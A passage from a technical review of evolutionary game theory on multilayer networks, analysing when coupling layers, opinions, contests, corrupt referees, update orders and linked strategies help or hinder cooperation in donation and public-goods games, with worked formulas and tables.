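where N is the number of players. The value is 17.1 for six players and about 439 for a hundred. It grows by roughly 4.5 with each additional player, so the rescue is of little practical use on a large star.

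Working through the formulas shows that layer one's requirement is a threshold for b2/c, not for b1/c as the supplement presents it, because b1 drops out of the condition. Cooperation in each star depends entirely on the benefits in the other. The correction does not change the joint result, because both ratios must exceed the same value.

Stars need no such rescue in the public-goods game, where a contributing leaf gets part of its own contribution back.

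The wheel, a ring whose players are all linked to a central hub, is even less favourable to cooperation. By itself it favours spite, in which a player accepts a lower payoff to make its neighbours worse off. Su and colleagues found that two suitably coupled wheels can favour cooperation in both layers. Coupling can also make cooperation harder in one layer while helping it in others. In an example with three layers, it made cooperation possible in two layers that could not support it alone, but for some values of the benefit in those two layers, it raised the threshold for cooperation in the third.

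### How common are such cases?

To see whether these examples are typical, Su and colleagues analysed every two-layer network of three to six players, with one cooperator starting in each layer. A case is a network together with the cooperator's starting position. In 46 per cent of single-layer cases with six players, some positive benefit favours cooperation. Coupling to a randomly chosen second layer raises this to 70 per cent. It also raises the share of pairs that can favour cooperation in both layers from 21 to 41 per cent.

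Coupling can also make it impossible for both layers to favour cooperation at once, whatever positive benefits they have. This happens in about 4 per cent of the pairs in which each layer can favour cooperation by itself.

Su and colleagues then generated scale-free networks of up to 300 players, with an average of four links per player in each layer, and drew 500 random starting arrangements for each. Coupling lowered the b1/c required for cooperation in layer one in 99.23 per cent of cases, but promoted cooperation in both layers at once in only 10.15 per cent. A different method of generating the networks gave 99.26 and 11.24 per cent.

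They also used the links of six real communities, including Renaissance Florentine families and 39 people surveyed at a Zambian tailor shop. On its own, the shop's social layer requires b1/c = 93.3 for cooperation. Coupling it to work relationships with b2/c = 30 lowers the requirement to 53.6, which still means that a donation's benefit must be more than fifty times its cost.

At δ = 0.2, cooperation in the tailor shop's social layer was 135.2 per cent more likely to take over than if payoffs had no effect. Su and colleagues present this as a measure of the effect of coupling, but they compare it with neutral copying, not with an uncoupled layer. Selection is also not weak at these payoffs. If half of a player's neighbours cooperate at b1 = 53.6, the player receives 26.8. At δ = 0.2, others are then about 200 times as likely to copy that player as one who earns nothing.

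### What counts as help

Su and colleagues give no fixed b2 for the figure of 99.23 per cent. Their methods count a small network as favourable if cooperation succeeds for some positive b1/c and b2/c. For the real communities, they report the lowest b1/c that suffices at any positive b2/c. The benefits in layer two can therefore differ from one starting position to the next, so the figure does not show that coupling two networks almost always makes cooperation easier, as it would if b2 were the same in every case.

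That freedom makes the test easy to pass. Layer two adds (φ01 − φ21)·b2 + φ20·c to the condition. This sum is positive for large enough b2 if φ01 exceeds φ21, and for small enough b2 if φ20 is positive. Coupling fails the test only if φ01 ≤ φ21 and φ20 ≤ 0.

The table shows how much this matters on a ring. It applies Su and colleagues' formulas to every distance between the cooperator in layer one and the cooperator in layer two. A distance of zero means the same player cooperates in both layers.

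| Distance | Number of positions | b1/c required at b2/c = 10 | Coupling lowers the requirement if b2/c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.94 | above 2.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.74 | above 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.43 | any positive value |
| 3 | 2 | 3.29 | below 0.97 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.27 | below about 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.27 | below about 1 |

For each of the ten positions, some positive b2 lowers the requirement, so coupling "helps" in 100 per cent of cases. But at b2/c = 10, coupling raises the requirement above 2.67 for five of the ten. At distances of three or more, coupling helps only if a donation in layer two is worth no more than it costs, so the group gains nothing from cooperation there.

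When the two cooperators are three apart, the harm already appears in the first round. If player 4 is the cooperator in layer two, player 3 receives 5 from it. Player 1, the cooperator in layer one, is then six units behind player 3 instead of one.

Selection can also favour cooperation in layer one when it lowers the cooperator's payoff there and benefits nobody. In more than a quarter of starting positions in the six real communities, a suitable b2 reduced the required b1/c to zero. On the ring with neighbouring cooperators, this happens once b2/c exceeds about 27. Su and colleagues describe such cases as cooperation with no immediate benefit in that layer, but a useless habit with the same effect on payoffs would spread just as well under the same conditions.

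These cases were more common when the first cooperators were close together. Adding or removing a link in one layer can also make cooperation possible in both, for example by linking the cooperator in layer two to the person who cooperates in layer one. Using either result requires knowing where the first cooperators are before changing the benefits or the links.

### When the gains average to zero

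The ten requirements in the table, counting each position once, average 2.67, which is exactly the value for an uncoupled ring. The two values match because, as Su and colleagues prove in their supplement, if the first cooperators in layer one are equally likely to appear at any position, layer two has no effect on their average chance of taking over under weak selection.

The reason is that the φ terms describe copying that ignores payoffs, so events in one layer cannot influence the other. As on a single network, one can trace any player's strategy in layer one back to a player at the start. If a single cooperator started at a random place among ten players, that starting player was the cooperator with probability 1/10, no matter whose strategy we trace. Cooperators in layer one are therefore no more likely than their competitors to be near cooperators in layer two.

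On average, φ01 therefore equals φ21 and φ00 equals φ20, so layer two's benefits and costs both cancel. The proof requires random placement only in layer one. Layer two can start from any fixed arrangement, and if its cooperators are also placed at random, all four φ terms are equal. In calculations for the ten-player ring, randomly placed cooperators in layer one were likewise equally likely to take over with or without layer two. This held for one cooperator in each layer and for two in layer one and three in layer two.

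For any fixed b2, then, the gains from coupling at some starting positions are offset by losses at others. Coupling therefore has no general tendency to help cooperation under weak selection unless the first cooperators are in favourable places. The positions that lose need not make up half of the total, since many small gains can balance a few large losses.

Su and colleagues, by contrast, call random placement a "pathological special case" that hides the effects of coupling, although they accept that it simplifies the mathematics and is reasonable when death rates are uniform and new types start out rare. It may not describe how cooperation starts among people, since someone who starts helping colleagues may already have generous friends. In the table, coupling favours cooperators who start in the same place or next to each other if b2 is high enough. But for the six real communities, Su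 and colleagues know only the links, so they test every position. Without knowing who cooperated first, random placement is a reasonable starting point, and it gives an average gain of zero.

In the public-goods simulations, cooperators also start at random, yet identical layers lower the survival threshold. The simulations probably differ from the proof because their selection is stronger. With K = 0.5, clusters that happen to match across layers survive while others disappear, so selection creates the match that was missing at the start. The weak-selection proof uses only the matches that would arise from copying that ignores payoffs.

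### Layers that separate

The more recent *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (Chen, Chen and Fu, 2026) finds the same kind of separation in a different way. Its model gives each player two traits, such as blood type and hair colour. In the main version, players meet in layer one only if they share the first trait and in layer two only if they share the second. They play a two-player game in each layer and add up the payoffs.

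A strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for each layer. A successful player can pass on its strategy to anyone in the population, not just its neighbours, and both probabilities pass together. Occasionally a player instead adopts a random strategy or a random trait. Since new strategies keep appearing, no strategy takes over for good. Selection favours cooperation in a layer if players cooperate there more than half the time in the long run.

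Let R be the payoff when both players cooperate and P when both defect. A cooperator who meets a defector earns S, and the defector earns T. Under weak selection, the condition for each layer is

σ·R + S > T + σ·P

where σ measures how much the layer's structure brings similar strategies together. Both the payoffs and σ have separate values for each layer, and the other layer's payoffs do not appear at all, although copying depends on the sum.

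In the donation game, the condition becomes b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). For 50 players, three possible values of a trait, a 4 per cent chance of a random strategy and a 2 per cent chance of a random trait, σ is 1.24 and the required b/c is 9.4. With an unlimited number of trait values, it falls to 4.6. More trait values divide the population into smaller circles, in which players more often share a strategy because they inherited it from the same source.

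As in the proof by Su and colleagues, the layers separate because new strategies are random. A new strategy that cooperates a lot in layer one is equally likely to cooperate a lot or a little in layer two. On average, the payoffs from layer two therefore favour neither cooperators nor defectors in layer one, even though players copy both behaviours together.

The separation applies to payoffs but not to traits. If a player's first trait limits which second traits are possible, fewer circles are available in layer two, which lowers σ there. Chen and colleagues also merged the layers. If all games have the same payoffs and R exceeds P, letting players meet only when they share both traits is at least as favourable to cooperation as either layer alone. Letting them meet when they share only one is less favourable than the layer with more trait values.

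At stronger selection, the layers can no longer be treated separately, and coupling reduces cooperation in the reported simulations. With the same prisoner's dilemma in both layers, players cooperated less at intermediate selection strengths than in an isolated layer. They still cooperated more than in an isolated layer with twice the selection strength, so larger payoff differences alone do not explain the effect of coupling. When one layer had a prisoner's dilemma and the other a snowdrift game, both layers had less cooperation than they did in isolation.

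The opposite happens on coupled lattices and identical public-goods layers, where players copy only neighbours, so matching clusters can form and spread. Here players can copy anyone, including someone with entirely different traits. The two kinds of model also differ in their games and in whether new strategies keep appearing, so we cannot conclude from the simulations that population-wide copying alone reverses the effect.

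### Public-goods games on several layers

None of these theorems gives a threshold for public-goods games on several layers. Wang and Su cover the group game on one network. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (Guo, Meng and Li, 2025) derives a condition for any combination of pairwise and group interactions and reports that group interactions lower the threshold, but it does not give each player a separate strategy in each layer. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (Bhaumik and Masuda, 2026) extends the theory of Su and colleagues to the case where the second layer has no dilemma, but the first layer still has a donation game.

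In their supplement, Su and colleagues allow each cooperator to give any fixed benefit to any player, at any cost, and assume only that benefits add up. Benefits add up in the standard public-goods game, so the general condition applies to it, as does the proof that the effects of layer two cancel for randomly placed cooperators. Neither covers games in which the benefit levels off as contributions rise.

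In the ring example, the ten players form groups of three in each layer, and each player's payoff is the average from its three groups. A player receives r/9 multiplied by a weighted count of cooperators, in which the player itself counts three times, each neighbour twice and each player two steps away once. Cooperators also lose one unit. Putting these payoffs into the condition gives r* = 2.25 for a single layer under the death-birth rule.

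Suppose a second layer is added with r = 3, the value at which its contributors exactly break even. The synergy factor required in layer one is then 2.13 if the first cooperators are neighbours and 2.36 if they are four or five steps apart. The average over all ten positions is again 2.25.

These changes are much smaller than in the donation game, where the requirement ranged from 1.74 to 3.29. One reason is that the second layer's benefit, b2, has no upper limit in a donation game, whereas a public-goods game is a dilemma only while the synergy factor is below the group size. A group of three therefore has no equivalent of settings like b2/c = 30, which produced the large reduction in the tailor shop.

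Applying the condition to the networks used in simulations would be harder, because it requires solving a system of equations whose size grows with the square of both the number of players and the number of layers. Two layers of 10,000 players, as in the 2017 public-goods study, would require hundreds of millions of equations. The system could be solved for networks with a few hundred players. A useful first test would compare identical layers with layers that share no links, using the same r and starting positions in both cases.

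## What if the second layer is not another copy of the same game?

Most coupled models so far use the same kind of dilemma in every layer. But a person may help a friend and also sit on a committee, learn from people they never work with, hold opinions unrelated to the game, or have a supervisor. Layers that represent these situations affect cooperation in different ways, and some can change the payoffs directly.

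### Pairs and groups of three

Group size alone can make two layers behave differently. With r = 2.2, a contributor gets back 1.10 for each unit contributed in a pair, but only 0.73 in a group of three. In a large, randomly mixing population, cooperation therefore spreads when people play in pairs but dies out when they play in groups of three.

Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, study players who must use the same strategy in both. If a share θ of the games has three players and the rest have two, a few cooperators can spread when

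(1 − θ)(r/2 − 1) + θ(r/3 − 1) > 0, or r > 6/(3 − θ)

With equal numbers of pairs and groups of three, the threshold is 2.4, so at r = 2.2 cooperation would not survive in the pairs if each player had a single strategy for both.

People can also treat pairs and larger groups differently but let habits carry over. Suppose that players have one strategy for pairs and another for threes, and compare payoffs only within the same size of group. At a rate g, they also copy their own behaviour from one size to the other. While cooperators are rare, their shares x in pairs and y in threes change as follows:

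- in pairs: dx/dt = (r/2 − 1)x + g(y − x)
- in threes: dy/dt = (r/3 − 1)y + g(x − y)

Solving these equations gives the highest rate of carry-over at which cooperators can still spread.

| r | Highest g at which cooperators spread |
|---|---|
| below 2 | none |
| 2.1 | 0.06 |
| 2.2 | 0.16 |
| 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 or more | no limit |

At r = 2.2, a weak habit brings some cooperation into groups of three, which would otherwise have none, but a strong habit spreads so much defection to the pairs that cooperation disappears from both. Below r = 2, there is no cooperation in either group size to spread. On a network, cooperators could also form clusters, so it would matter whether the same people meet in pairs and in threes.

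Llabrés and colleagues also let the value of a contribution depend on how many others contribute. Each additional cooperator adds δ times as much as the one before. If δ is below 1 in pairs and above 1 in groups of three, both full cooperation and a mixture of cooperators and defectors can be stable. As cooperation becomes common, interactions in pairs discourage further cooperation, while those in groups of three reward it more.

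For example, suppose r = 2.3, a quarter of the games are played in threes, and δ is 0.5 in pairs and 1.73 in threes. The population then settles at 60 per cent cooperators if it starts below 88 per cent, and at full cooperation if it starts above. But with the other values fixed, both outcomes are possible only if δ in threes lies in the narrow range between about 1.723 and 1.735.

### Playing with some people and learning from others

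A second layer may contain no game and only determine whom players copy, as in the degree-mixing simulations. When players copy only the people they play with, cooperation spreads next to where it already exists, but when they copy people elsewhere, a player can start contributing where nobody else does.

On the square lattice with r = 3, a cooperator deep inside a cluster earns 10 from its five groups, while a defector far from any cooperator earns nothing. If the two can compare payoffs, the defector will almost certainly copy the cooperator. The new cooperator is then the only contributor in all its groups and earns −2, while each defector next to it earns 1.2. Copying at a distance spreads cooperation to players who lack the cooperating neighbours that made it profitable.

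If players can copy anyone, the clusters eventually break up, and a cooperator's only advantage is what it gets back from its own contributions. It contributes five units and gets back r, so cooperation needs r > 5 in a large population. Under the death-birth rule, the weak-selection threshold r* rises to 5, from 3.57 when players copy their neighbours on the lattice. Under the Fermi rule, r* is already 5 when players copy their neighbours, so completely separating the layers doesn't change it.

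Su, Wang and Stanley (2018) study the group game with a further layer in *Understanding spatial public goods games on three-layer networks*, and note that collective interactions in spatial structures are complicated to analyse. Wang and Su point out that earlier weak-selection theory for public-goods games applied only when everyone had the same number of links.

Several studies have found that cooperation does best when people play with and learn from the same partners. Inaba and Akiyama looked for exceptions. They started with networks of 1,000 players, each with about four links. They then widened the playing layer, the copying layer or both by linking each player to everyone within a chosen number of steps.

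In the public-goods game, they kept play local and gradually widened the copying layer. Cooperation fell at first, as expected, but then recovered or stopped falling under both the death-birth and the Fermi rule, whereas earlier work had found a steady decline. Even with this recovery, separate layers were not always better than matching ones. In some examples, cooperation with very wide copying remained below its level with purely local copying.

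Those examples also used r = 5, which means that a contributor on a regular network with groups of five gets back exactly what it contributes. With very wide copying, neither strategy has a clear advantage, so runs that start with half the players cooperating should end in full cooperation about half the time. Inaba and Akiyama report similar trends at other values of r, but r = 5 is a poor test of whether wide copying can overcome a dilemma.

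Widening the playing layer instead eliminated public-goods cooperation, partly because the groups grew. On a network with four links per player, linking everyone within two steps can increase a group from 5 members to as many as 17. With r still at 5, a contributor gets back only 0.29 of each unit contributed. Separating the effect of a mismatch from that of larger groups would require keeping r/G constant, where G is the group size.

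In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation sometimes rose sharply when play extended to two steps and copying remained local, then fell again when play extended further. Some of these peaks appeared only when the strength-of-selection parameter was small. A small value makes payoffs matter more under the Fermi rule as printed, but less under the death-birth rule.

### Opinions with nothing at stake

Opinions or fashions can also spread through a layer. In Bhaumik and Masuda's model, players play a donation game in layer one and hold one of two opinions in layer two. One opinion adds a fixed amount s to its holder's payoff, regardless of what opinions others hold. Players copy strategies and opinions separately, but compare total payoffs in both cases.

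Under the death-birth rule, selection favours cooperation when

(θ1 − θ3)·b + θ2·c − s·φ20 > 0

This is the earlier condition for two donation games, except that in layer two the holder of the opinion now gets a payoff of s and no one else benefits. If φ20 is negative, cooperators hold the opinion more often than their competitors do, so a positive s helps cooperation. If φ20 is positive, the opposite is true, and a positive s hurts cooperation. If either φ20 or s is zero, coupling has no effect.

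The table again uses the ring of ten players, with one cooperator in layer one and one holder of the profitable opinion in layer two. It shows the required b/c when the opinion is worth as much as a donation costs (s = c). Without coupling, the required b/c is 2.67.

| Where the opinion starts | Number of positions | b/c required |
|---|---|---|
| With the cooperator | 1 | 2.39 |
| With a neighbour | 2 | 2.57 |
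| Two steps away | 2 | 2.74 |
| Three or more steps away | 5 | 2.73 |

The opinion makes cooperation easier from three positions and harder from seven. The average is again 2.67, because the result for randomly placed cooperators also applies to payoffs that depend only on a player's own opinion.

Bhaumik and Masuda examined all two-layer networks of six players, with every possible starting position for one cooperator and one holder of the new opinion. In 17.4 per cent of the 2,763,739 distinct cases, layer one satisfies θ1 > θ3, so a larger benefit makes cooperation easier. Among these, an advantage for the new opinion helps cooperation in 37 per cent and hurts it in 63 per cent. A disadvantage has the opposite effect in each case. Layer one favours spite rather than cooperation in 81 per cent of all cases, though they report that most larger networks favour cooperation.

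They conclude that coupling "robustly enhances cooperation in many cases". As with two donation games, the benefit depends on choosing the second layer's payoff to suit the starting positions.

An opinion can help more reliably if it is about cooperation itself. Suppose each player has a strategy in the game and says publicly whether people should cooperate. With probability γ per round, a player makes the two agree, and is equally likely to change its strategy to match its opinion or its opinion to match its strategy. Otherwise it copies others separately in each layer. When a player meets someone with an opinion different from its own, it adopts that opinion with probability β if it is the cooperative one and 1 − β if it is not. A β above one half could represent a successful media campaign.

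In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperative opinion grows at a rate of (1 − γ)(2β − 1), while players who bring their opinions into line with their behaviour remove it at a rate of at most γ/2. Full defection therefore cannot last if

(1 − γ)(2β − 1) > γ/2

This condition does not involve the game's payoffs. With γ = 0.2, it requires β to exceed 0.5625. At β = 0.7, the opinion grows at a rate of 0.32 and disappears at a rate of no more than 0.10, so some players will always cooperate.

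Cooperation may remain rare, however. Suppose that, before allowing for γ, defection spreads in the game at a rate of 1 and the cooperative opinion at a rate of 0.4. With γ = 0.2, the population settles into a state where 73 per cent of players favour cooperation but only 9 per cent cooperate.

If β is exactly one half, the opinion layer has no bias of its own, and a few cooperators can spread only if they could do so without it. In a well-mixed population, the second layer therefore helps cooperation get started only when there is a campaign behind the opinion.

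### When cooperation pays for a contest

The second layer can also determine how productive contributions are. *Evolution of cooperation and competition in multilayer networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) couples a public-goods game to a contest for shares of a fixed resource. Each player makes either a low effort, at a cost of 1, or a high effort, at a cost of 6 in most simulations. Shares are proportional to effort, so a high effort wins more of the resource but adds nothing to it. All players would therefore be better off if everyone made a low effort.

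Each player has a separate strategy in each layer and compares payoffs only within that layer. The layers affect each other through their conditions. More contributors to the public good increase the resource available in the contest, while more high effort in the contest lowers the synergy factor of the public good. If N_D of the five players in a contest group make a high effort, the matching public-goods group has a synergy factor of

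r[1 − η(2N_D/5 − 1)]

where η is the strength of the feedback. With r = 3.7 and η = 0.4, the factor is 5.18 if nobody makes a high effort and 2.22 if everyone does. In the first case, contributing even raises a player's own income.

When the contest's resource is small, few players find high effort worthwhile, and most cooperate in both layers. As the resource grows, high effort becomes more common, and cooperation in the public-goods game eventually collapses. That collapse shrinks the resource again, so players may return to low effort in the contest while everyone still defects in the public-goods game. With a still larger resource, players end up choosing high effort in the contest and defecting in the public-goods game.

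Making the public good more productive can also set cooperation back. At r = 3.5, cooperation on the public good stayed low until everyone in the contest was making a low effort, and then it spread. At r = 3.55, it recovered earlier, while some players were still making a high effort. The recovery enlarged the prize, which led more players to make a high effort, and contributions fell again. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger feedback could help or harm cooperation, depending on the resource and the synergy factor.

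### Referees who take bribes

In *Third-Party Intervention of Cooperation in Multilayer Networks*, the second layer consists of peacemakers, troublemakers or a mixture of the two, who supervise two-player games and deliberately change the payoffs. A minority of interveners can raise cooperation, but intervention can also reduce it.

Ling, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised cooperation on interdependent public goods games*, placed a referee over each group on a square lattice. A fair referee takes a fraction f of each defector's share of the pool. A corrupt referee imposes no fine but collects a bribe q from each defector. If the share is R, the payoffs in one group are

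- for a cooperator: R − 1
- for a defector under a fair referee: (1 − f)R
- for a defector under a corrupt referee: R − q

Fair referees receive a fixed fee m, while corrupt ones receive only bribes. Referees, like players, copy neighbours who earn more. With m = 0.5 and q = 0.2, a corrupt referee earns more than a fair one if at least three of the five players in its group defect.

Cooperation can survive even if every referee is corrupt, because defectors still have to pay the bribe. The bribe reduces a defector's lead over cooperators in the same group from 1 to 1 − q, which has almost the same effect as lowering the cost of contributing by q. The survival threshold should therefore fall from about 3.74 to about 3.74(1 − q). The table compares this estimate with the simulations of Ling and colleagues.

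| Bribe q | Fine f | Estimate with only corrupt referees | Simulated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.99 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.99 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.99 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.62 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.2 |

When the fine is small or the bribe is large, the bribe accounts for nearly all of the fall. Larger fines matter more when bribes are small. At q = 0.4, cooperators survive when r is at least 2.2, but fair referees survive only when it is at least 2.4. Between these values, cooperation depends entirely on corrupt referees.

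The simulated thresholds are approximate because the lattices had only 50 players a side, far fewer than Perc and colleagues recommend. The comparison with 3.74 may also slightly exaggerate the benefit of referees, since that value comes from simulations with more noise, which raises the threshold.

Above these thresholds, cooperators and fair referees form matching clusters that support each other, as clusters of cooperators do on coupled lattices. Where cooperators are common, corrupt referees collect few bribes and tend to copy fair ones. The fair referees' fines then make it harder for defectors to return.

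Ling and colleagues also describe a 2022 model by Shi and co-workers in which referees can be corrupted. In that model, relatively developed institutions could resist corruption, and intervention always improved social efficiency, even when the system was completely corrupt. One possible reason even corrupt intervention could help is that bribes act as a charge on defection.

Supervision is not free in practice, but nobody in the model of Ling and colleagues pays for honest referees. The fee m comes from outside the system. Defectors pay bribes to corrupt referees, and fines go to no one. Fines could not fund the fee permanently, because they would stop once everyone cooperated.

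An equal tax on all players would leave the thresholds unchanged, since it cancels out when two players compare payoffs. It would also be affordable once cooperation is established. At r = 2.6, a player surrounded by cooperators earns 8 per round, while the fee in most simulations is 0.5. The tax would be harder to collect at the start, when many players earn little or lose money.

Charging only the players whose referee is fair would be riskier. Fair referees and cooperators cluster in the same places, so cooperators would pay most of the charge and their neighbours would be less likely to copy them. Fair referees could then weaken the cooperation they are meant to protect, unless defectors lose more in fines than cooperators pay in fees.

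## How far do the results depend on how players decide and learn?

In most simulations, players copy better-off neighbours with a fixed amount of noise, and they neither plan ahead nor remember what others did. Some results change only slightly under other assumptions, but others disappear because players who work out their own best choice would never contribute at the synergy factors where extra layers help imitators cooperate.

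### Noise and summed payoffs

In the 2017 simulations of Battiston and colleagues, the survival threshold fell from 3.75 on one layer to 2.35 on ten identical layers, with the noise K at 0.5 throughout. Part of that fall could come from adding payoffs across layers. Suppose Ana cooperates and Ben defects in all M layers, and their surroundings are the same in each. If Ana earns Δ more than Ben in one layer, she earns MΔ more in total. The Fermi rule depends only on the ratio of this difference to K, so Ben copies her as if the difference were Δ and the noise were K/M. With ten layers, K = 0.5 therefore works like K = 0.05.

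If the layers are unrelated, the other M − 1 layers instead add a random amount to the comparison whose typical size grows with the square root of M − 1. The table shows how this affects a lead of 0.4 in the layer where Ben may copy Ana, assuming that each unrelated layer adds a random difference with a standard deviation of 3.

| Layers | Probability that Ben copies Ana |
|---|---|
| One | 0.69 |
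| Ten, same behaviour and surroundings in each | 0.9997 |
| Ten, unrelated | 0.52 |

This arithmetic alone does not show how much of the simulated fall comes from lower effective noise. Battiston and colleagues say they chose K = 0.5 "without loss of generality" and cite single-layer work by Szolnoki and colleagues. But in that work the threshold in group games fell as noise decreased, so a single layer with K = 0.05 should also have a threshold below 3.75.

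However, more noise can sometimes increase cooperation. In *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, Guan, Wu and Wang (2007) varied the noise in a public-goods game on a single square lattice. As noise increased, the share of cooperators could rise, fall, or peak or dip at intermediate noise. The pattern depended on r, on whether some players were better at passing on their strategies, and on whether all players updated at once.

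Raising K in proportion to the number of layers, or averaging payoffs over layers, would keep the effective noise fixed. Kleineberg averaged payoffs, but only for two-player games on scale-free layers. A direct test would be to repeat the ten-layer simulations with K = 5. If every player behaved the same way in all layers, the threshold would return to 3.75. Any remaining gain would have to come from players who behave differently in different layers.

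### Changing all layers together or one at a time

People may reconsider one relationship at a time or change their behaviour everywhere at once. Allen and Hoyle (2016), in *Asynchronous updates can promote the evolution of cooperation on multiplex networks*, compared the two in a public-goods game on two independent Erdős–Rényi layers. The 1,000 players had an average of three links per layer and added up their payoffs from both layers. In one version, each player chose a neighbour in each layer and could copy both before anyone's payoffs changed. In the other, each player updated in one randomly chosen layer, and the simulation recalculated all payoffs before the next update.

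Players cooperated more when they updated one layer at a time than when they updated both together. The difference was largest when each cooperator divided a single unit among its groups and the noise was 0.5. At r = 3.04, almost nobody cooperated when both layers were updated together, compared with between 30 and 100 per cent of players under one-at-a-time updating.

| Game | Noise | Effect of updating one layer at a time |
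|---|---|---|
| Public goods, one cost per player | 0.5 | Large increase near the threshold |
| Public goods, one cost per player | 0 | Small increase, with much overlap between runs |
| Public goods, one cost per game | 0.5 | Smaller increase than with one cost per player |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Fermi rule | 0.1 | Small increase for b between 1.61 and 1.86 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, copying in proportion to the payoff difference | none | Clear effect at low b, little at high b |

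Allen and Hoyle explain these differences by how sensitive copying is to changes in a player's surroundings. If one neighbour's switch can make a likely imitation unlikely, it matters whether payoffs are recalculated after that switch and before the player decides whether to copy. In the case with the large effect, about 45 per cent of copying probabilities changed from one recalculation to the next.

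That explains why the order matters, but not why it favours cooperators. One possible reason is that a player's switch in one layer affects its next decision in the other. If everyone has three links per layer and each cooperator divides one unit among its four groups, a player at r = 3.04 gets back 0.76 of the unit it contributes. It therefore gains 0.24 by stopping its contribution in a layer and loses 0.24 by starting one.

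Ana cooperates in both layers and compares herself with one defector in each, both of whom have a total payoff 0.3 higher than hers. If she updates both layers together, she copies both defectors with a probability of 0.42. If she updates them in turn, copying the first defector raises her payoff and cuts the second's lead to 0.06, so the probability that she copies both falls to 0.34.

The effect is reversed for a defector who sees two cooperators who each earn 0.3 more. Copying the first lowers the defector's income, so the second is then 0.54 ahead, and the chance of copying both rises from 0.42 to 0.48. Updating the layers in turn therefore slows the spread of defection from one layer to the other and speeds up the spread of cooperation. The calculation assumes that Ana's choice in one layer does not affect the income of the neighbour she looks at in the other, which is reasonable when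 layers share few links.

Allen and Hoyle also report that players updating in turn copied better-off neighbours less often than the Fermi rule predicts. The copying rule was the same in both versions, so the gap probably arose because some recorded payoffs had changed by the time the player decided.

The 2017 simulations updated one player in one layer at a time, which may favour cooperation more than other update orders. Their thresholds could therefore be too low for people who change their behaviour in every layer at once. Allen and Hoyle used only independent layers, so their results do not show whether the gain from identical layers would remain if players updated every layer at once.

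### Working out the best choice

A player who knows the rules of the game could choose the best response to its neighbours' actions instead of copying them. In the standard public-goods game with groups of five, the network then has no effect, because a contributor gets back only r/5 of each unit whatever the others do, and this return is the same on every additional layer.

Best responders therefore contribute nothing when r is below 5 and always contribute when it is above 5, for any number of layers and any overlap. Imitators can sustain some cooperation at r = 3.4 on two identical layers, and some of them still defect at r = 5.5. The gains from overlap in these simulations thus depend on players copying one another. When players can choose how much effort to give, the best response may be an intermediate amount.

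In other games, best responders and imitators can both cooperate but settle on different outcomes. In *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks: coordination and equilibrium selection*, Raducha and San Miguel (2023) compared three decision rules in coordination games, where each player does best by matching the other's choice. Two players who choose A earn 1 each, and two who choose B earn nothing. A player who chooses A against B loses money, so B can be the safer choice. Because public-goods games have different incentives, these results do not carry over to them directly.

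The payoffs in the two layers favoured opposite choices with equal strength. In one example, a player did better with A in layer one if more than 30 per cent of its neighbours chose A, but in layer two only if more than 70 per cent did. A share q of players belonged to both layers and had to make the same choice in each. At every update, the simulation picked one layer and used only that layer's payoffs.

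- Under the replicator rule, a player looks at a random neighbour and copies it with a probability proportional to how much more it earned.
- Under best response, a player makes the choice that would earn most against its neighbours' current choices.
- Under unconditional imitation, a player copies its most successful neighbour if that neighbour earned more.

When the layers shared no players, the players in each layer settled on that layer's preferred choice under all three rules. With enough shared players, players in all layers settled on the same choice, but the rule affected which one.

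| Rule | When the layers first agree | When everyone belongs to both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Often only on A | More often on A |
| Best response | On A or B, equally often | On A or B equally often if the games are similar; otherwise half choose each |
| Unconditional imitation | Only on A for some pairs of games | On A or B equally often if the games are similar; more often on B as they differ more |

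Best response is symmetric in the example because, when half the neighbours choose A, the incentive to choose A in layer one equals the incentive to choose B in layer two. Imitators also notice how much others earn. A player with eight neighbours who all choose A earns 8, while one whose neighbours all choose B earns nothing, so copying gives A an advantage that best responders ignore.

The rules also differed in how many players the layers had to share before they agreed. Under best response, the required share ranged from half the players to all of them, depending on how different the games were. Under unconditional imitation, almost any share was enough. But Raducha and San Miguel ran unconditional imitation on networks where all players were linked to each other, and the other two rules on networks with eight links per player, so some of the difference could come from the network. Varying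 the overlap between the layers' links made no difference in their simulations, unlike in the public-goods game.

### Strategies that link games

People who meet repeatedly can also respond to what a partner did earlier. If two colleagues also share a flat, one may stop helping at work because the other has stopped cleaning the kitchen. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) studies this with pairs of players who meet in two repeated donation games. Cooperating costs 1 in each game and gives the partner 5 in game one and 3 in game two.

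The simulations had 50 players with no network structure, who all started by always defecting. Players copied successful strategies and occasionally tried random new ones. Some simulations let players respond to a partner's last move only in the same game, while others let them respond across games.

| Strategies | Cooperation in game one | Cooperation in game two |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 74.1% | 37.5% |
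| Linked | 87.2% | 64.4% |

When players could link the games, they mostly learned to cooperate fully with a partner who had just cooperated in both, and to cooperate less in both games after a defection in either. Donahue and colleagues call this Linked Tit-for-Tat.

Linking helps because a valuable game can provide the punishment for defecting in a less valuable one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of cooperating in each game after the partner has defected only in game two. The partner saved 1 by defecting, so the expected loss in the next round must be at least as large:

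5(1 − p₁) + 3(1 − p₂) ≥ 1

When the games are linked, a player can forgive the defection completely in game two (p₂ = 1) and still deter it by cooperating in game one with probability at most 0.8. Without linking, the player can punish the defection only in game two, and must cooperate there with probability at most two thirds to deter it.

Linking the games lets more strategies sustain cooperation in both, so players find one more easily by trial and error. These strategies also last longer. A population using one withstood an average of about 1,000 random new strategies when the games were not linked and more than 18,000 when they were. However, linking slightly reduced cooperation in a coordination game where players already cooperated a lot.

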